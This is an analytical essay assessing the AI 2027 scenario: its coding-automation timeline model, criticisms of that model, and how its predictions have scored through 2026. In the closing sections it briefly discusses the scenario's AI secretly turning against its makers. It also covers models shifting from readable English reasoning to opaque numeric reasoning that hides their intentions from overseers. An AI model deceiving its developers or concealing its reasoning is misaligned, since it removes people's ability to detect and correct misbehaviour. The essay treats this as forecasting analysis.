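The strongest criticisms of *AI 2027* concern its forecast of when AI will automate coding. The forecast relied mainly on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the original version, Lifland assigned a 45 per cent chance to exponential growth in these horizons, 45 per cent to faster growth and 10 per cent to slower growth.

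In the faster case, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes d months and each one after it takes r times as long as the one before, where r is less than 1, then infinitely many doublings fit into

d / (1 − r)

months. With d = 4 and r = 0.9, time horizons become infinite after 40 months. With r = 0.95, it takes 80 months. Nobody has measured r precisely, yet a change of 0.05 moves the date by more than three years. The current time horizon doesn't appear in the formula at all, so an AI that can do only one-minute tasks would reach infinity at the same time as one that can already do a day's work. The authors' models were more complicated than this, and mostly measured progress by computing power and algorithms instead of months, but Lifland agrees that the shape of the curve is very hard to set.

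He argues that AI will eventually be better than the best humans at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which ordinary exponential growth can never reach. He also thinks that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because an AI that can manage a century of work can already plan and correct its mistakes. This is a good argument that growth will speed up at some point, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland based the figure partly on his intuitions about how hard various jumps would be and partly on a loose check against past data.

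A blogger called titotal published a long critique of the forecasts, and another critic, Peter Johnson, had already found problems in them. Lifland accepts that both were right on some points, but he thinks titotal's view of the whole exercise is too dismissive of the value of such forecasts. The authors revised the model in July 2025, which pushed its median date for superhuman coding back by a year and a half.

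The authors also found that a graph on the scenario's website did not show a real result of their model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the time horizons METR measured grew at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve but 1.04 times the pace of a correct one. The same progress could therefore look a third slower than the scenario or almost exactly on schedule, depending on which curve was used.

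By August 2026 they had a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled coders' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that companies would no longer need human coders when the speed-up reached 20 times. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date in the spring of 2028.

Two other methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured figures that confirmed their existing views. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test influential AI forecasting models as adversarially as they test climate models.

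The story was not derived from the model, so errors in the model damage it less than one might expect. Lifland says the timing forecast mostly explained the authors' reasoning, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The model therefore provided little independent support for the date.

### How has it scored?

The scores have risen over 2026.

| Date | Scorer | Result |
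|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI Futures Project | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| April 2026 | An independent online tracker | 27 of 53 predictions confirmed, ahead or on track |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Progress at about 70–90% of the predicted pace |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project, using METR's estimate | AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead |

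The 65 per cent in February was an average over categories such as revenue and computing power. Taking the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75 per cent or a median of 84, but seven of them were about computing power, and the authors didn't want one subject to dominate.

The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5. AI Futures Project also reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. As of August 2026, the least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, which had barely changed according to a survey.

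The tracker's figure of 27 out of 53 is just over half. Of the other predictions, 4 are rated as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Leaving out those not yet testable raises the share to 61 per cent, and leaving out the emerging ones as well raises it to 87 per cent. The tracker is useful for finding which predictions are failing, but the overall percentage means little without a rule for counting the undecided ones.

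FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the story with events instead of calculating a score. FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed the most cautious estimates to the original timing forecast because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. In April 2026, they changed their median date for superhuman coding from 2032 to 2031.

The scenario's best example is hacking, which its AI becomes good at as a side effect of being trained to write code. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Because the scenario had described the mechanism as well as the result, Anthropic's report is good evidence for that part of it.

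Another of FutureSearch's parallels is much looser. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathize with AI safety, as the government tightens security. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on the use of its models. Both events involve suspicion of people who worry about safety. But OpenBrain and the government are working more closely together at that point, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open conflict. A sympathetic reader can find a parallel to almost any event in a story this detailed, so the dated predictions are a fairer test.

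The November result surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up overall progress by 1.7 times or more in November. On this measure, the April 2025 story did better than the model, which they had spent more than a year improving. They had also moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November its authors all thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

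### What early accuracy supports

The scenario's record so far is good evidence that its authors understood where AI was heading in 2025 and 2026. Some of their predictions were easy, as they admit. For example, companies already had written specifications for how their models should behave. But the rapid rise of coding agents, the growth in revenue and the early signs of AI-assisted research were not obvious to everyone in April 2025.

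How much this record supports the later steps depends on whether people who doubt those steps expected something different by now. Suppose a sceptic thinks that AI will automate coding on schedule, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments will then limit overall progress to twice its old speed. This sceptic's predictions for 2025 and 2026 are almost the same as the scenario's, so we can't use those years to tell which is right. The record is stronger evidence against a sceptic who thought AI would hardly help with research.

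The remaining disagreement is large, even between people who know how the past 18 months have gone. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion in November between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 per cent chance to an explosion in capabilities before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Erdil gives it about 20 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

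Early accuracy is even weaker evidence of whether the AI would secretly turn against its makers. A forecast can be right about revenue and coding but wrong about an AI's goals, because those trends don't reveal its goals. AI 2027 compares predicting the strategy of AI more capable than humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and warns that its story becomes much less certain after 2026. Each uncertain step also makes the whole story less probable, however vividly Scott Alexander describes it.

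But one condition for the later steps should soon be testable. In the story, OpenBrain's models switch in the spring of 2027 from reasoning in readable English to reasoning in long strings of numbers, which makes their intentions much harder to detect. The authors write that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice misbehaviour much more easily, and the story should be more optimistic. Companies will know how their models reason, but outsiders may have to rely on what the companies disclose.
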